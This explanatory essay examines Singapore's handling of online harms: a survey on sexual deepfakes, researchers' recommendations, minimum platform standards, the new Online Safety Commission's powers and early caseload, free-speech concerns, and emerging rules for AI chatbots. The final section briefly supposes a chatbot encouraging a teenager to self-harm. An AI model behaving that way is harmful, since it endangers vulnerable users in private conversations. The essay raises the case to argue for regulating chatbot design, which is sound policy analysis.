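The ranking reveals little about how respondents viewed sexual deepfakes. The item on deepfakes doesn't mention sex, so some respondents may have pictured a fake nude and others a fake advertisement. The item on intimate images refers to images that someone "recorded", which a deepfake isn't. Neither the item that ranked first nor the one that ranked 13th therefore clearly covers sexual deepfakes. Respondents did name deepfakes as a severe harm in their own words, but the paper doesn't report how many did. Soon later wrote that the study had identified deepfakes as a severe harm, which is true of those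 written answers but not of the ranking.

About 60% of respondents said they had encountered online harms in the previous year. 79.3% said that laws holding perpetrators accountable would be very or extremely helpful, and 77.0% said the same of faster removal by platforms. The paper presents the results as strong support for the bill then before the public. But even the least popular of the 16 remedies was rated that helpful by 62.9%, and the question didn't mention drawbacks, such as the removal of legitimate posts. The results show that people want help, but they don't measure how much power people would give the state to provide it.

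### What the study recommends

Chew and colleagues recommend making deepfake pornography an explicit crime, without requiring proof that the offender intended harm or knew of it. They acknowledge that the Penal Code, the Films Act and the Protection from Harassment Act can already apply, but argue that these laws don't address the nature and scale of AI-made images. They also want immediate takedown orders and damages for victims, and cite new laws in Australia and South Korea.

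In 2018, Soon and Goh wanted the law to consider intent. There is good reason to treat sexual deepfakes differently, because nobody makes one of a real person by accident and the victim suffers whatever the maker intended. The argument is weaker for a teenager who forwards an image to friends without thinking. The paper doesn't distinguish makers from forwarders, though it does propose rehabilitation for young people who act out of ignorance. It cites a Singaporean programme of therapy before sentencing, which had taken 97 offenders since January 2024, 41 of them for sexual crimes such as upskirt filming.

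Other recommendations concern help for victims. Victims interviewed had feared that nobody would believe them or that their names would reach the press, and a lawyer said judges had disagreed about whether naked photographs online justified an urgent order. The paper therefore recommends that the planned Online Safety Commission publish guides in several languages, with clear steps and expected timelines. It also proposes lessons tailored to age and sex, a national website for sharing good practice, and more agreements with other countries, since many offenders are abroad.

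### The case for minimum platform standards

Victims usually turn to platforms first. In February 2025 IMDA researchers found that platforms had failed to act immediately on more than half of legitimate complaints about harmful posts, according to Reuters' *New Singapore law empowers commission to block harmful online content* (2025). One man interviewed for the November study complained that Instagram flagged his own pictures as explicit but did nothing when he reported pictures of him that others had posted without his consent.

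That month, in *Fighting online harms for a safer digital space in Singapore*, Soon used the platforms' first annual safety reports to argue for binding standards. All six designated services had moderation and safety tools, but some fell short in protecting children and handling users' reports. She concluded that policymakers should "mandate minimum standards for platform responsiveness". In the study with Chew and Kaur, Soon also called for platforms to publish their response times and the outcomes of complaints.

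This is a harder line than in 2018, when Soon and Goh hoped that companies would regulate themselves, and IMDA's finding helps to justify it. But Soon doesn't specify in either text how many hours a platform should have, or what would count as an adequate answer. The standard matters because a rule that measures only speed rewards a platform for deleting whatever anyone complains about. A better rule would also count wrongful removals.

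### What the Online Safety Commission can do

Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Act created the Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026.

A complainant must be a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with another recognised connection to Singapore, according to the Ministry of Law's *Annex Proposed New Law to Empower Victims of Online Harms*. Parents can report for children under 18, and anyone else can report for a victim with the victim's written permission. Reporting is free, according to the ministry's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026*.

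The Commission handles five harms so far: online harassment, stalking, doxxing, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. Eight more will follow in stages, according to Rajah & Tann Asia, another law firm. Victims of harassment or stalking must complain to the platform first and wait 24 hours. Victims of the other three harms can go straight to the Commission.

If the commissioner has reason to suspect that a harm has occurred, he can order the person who posted the content, the administrator of a group or the platform to take content down, restrict an account or let the victim post a reply. The Commission can also make platforms hand over information about a perpetrator's identity, as Mothership (2025) reported when the bill appeared. Anyone who ignores an order faces penalties. Victims can also sue perpetrators under the Act and, in some circumstances, platforms.

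The woman in the Telegram example would be better off than in 2025. If the Commission treats the fake nude as intimate image abuse, she needn't wait for Telegram to act. Lee and Koh (2026) describe the power over group administrators in *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims*. It matters here because it extends to closed chats, where Soon and Goh had thought POFMA was of limited use. She would still need someone in the group to tell her about the image and preferably save a screenshot, and no order can reliably retrieve the copies on 60 phones.

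### The first months

The Commission had seen about 200 cases by 24 July, and the victims included two children whose phone numbers and photographs someone had posted online (Koh, 2026, *Young victims of doxxing among 200 cases*). It received more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment. By late September, over 90% of the reports it referred to platforms had been resolved (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*). That rate is encouraging, but it covers only referred reports and doesn't show how quickly the content came down or whether it reappeared.

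Victims were relieved to have somewhere to go but found the process laborious, according to AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026). They had to fill in separate forms to get content removed, to seek compensation and to identify an anonymous offender. The police and each platform also had their own forms. A 25-year-old said that a victim dealing with ten platforms was "basically forced to become a lawyer within a week". A woman threatened with AI-generated sexual images wanted to give her account once and tick boxes for where it should go.

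The Commission had promised to work as fast as possible but gave no timeframe, although Chew, Soon and Kaur had asked for expected timelines seven months earlier. The interviews involve only a few people and date from the Commission's first week, so some of these problems may have been temporary. But the repeated forms result from how the process is designed, so more staff won't remove them.

One of the victims, the content creator Renae Cheng, had spent two years reporting AI-generated TikTok videos that showed a stranger kissing and groping her. TikTok replied that the videos did not break its rules. Her harasser lives abroad, so an order to the platform would probably help her more than the right to sue him.

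### Worries about state power over speech

In 2022 Sim and Lim asked what a law on harmful content would mean for freedom of expression. The same worry applies to the Commission, because it can order removals on suspicion, before harm is proved in court, and because the government set it up under IMDA, the state's media regulator.

The government argues that it needs these powers because victims need help quickly. Teo, the digital minister, told Parliament that the law would give them "timely, effective, and accessible redress", according to Mothership (2025). The Act's design also supports the government's case. A case under the Act starts with a victim's complaint rather than a minister's view of the public interest, and most of the five harms, such as publishing a stranger's nude photographs, have little to do with political debate.

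This reply is convincing for intimate images and child abuse but less so for harassment, since a politician or a business owner might describe persistent criticism that way. Francis Ng, the commissioner, discussed in an October podcast whether it is always clear that harm has occurred, and talked about a case where context mattered (Zachariah (2026), in *500+ reports in 2 months*). These cases fall into Soon's grey areas, for which a right of reply is often the better remedy because it leaves the original post up. An industry participant in the 2024 focus groups suggested that, for contested opinions about vaccines, a platform could limit how far a post spreads instead of removing its author.

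### Plans for AI chatbots

The code of practice covers social media but not chatbots. In July 2026 the government issued voluntary guidelines asking chatbot providers to publish a plain-language "info card", which Teo compared to a medicine label. The card explains what the chatbot can and can't do, how it uses data and where to report problems. Google and Meta said they intend to refer to the guidelines over the following year, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026).

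Binding rules may follow. By the end of August the government was closely watching chatbots as another place where children need protection (Berita Harian's *S'pura sedia ambil langkah berwaspada kawal 'AI chatbot' demi keselamatan kanak-kanak* (2026)). In September it was considering whether to extend its online safety measures to chatbots and gaming platforms, after MPs complained that the existing safeguards apply only to designated social media and app stores (CNA's *Singapore government strengthening measures to protect youths online and offline* (2026)). It can look to the European Union as a model, which placed ChatGPT under its strictest online safety rules on 31 August (Chee's *EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint* (2026)).

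Laws written for social media will not fit chatbots easily, because they mostly deal with content that one user posts and a platform carries to others. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, no other user has posted anything. The company that runs the service also built the system that wrote the words, which makes it both sender and channel in the terms of *Borrowing Berlo*. A duty to take down posts is of little use in a private conversation, so regulation would have to cover how companies design and test chatbots before children use them.
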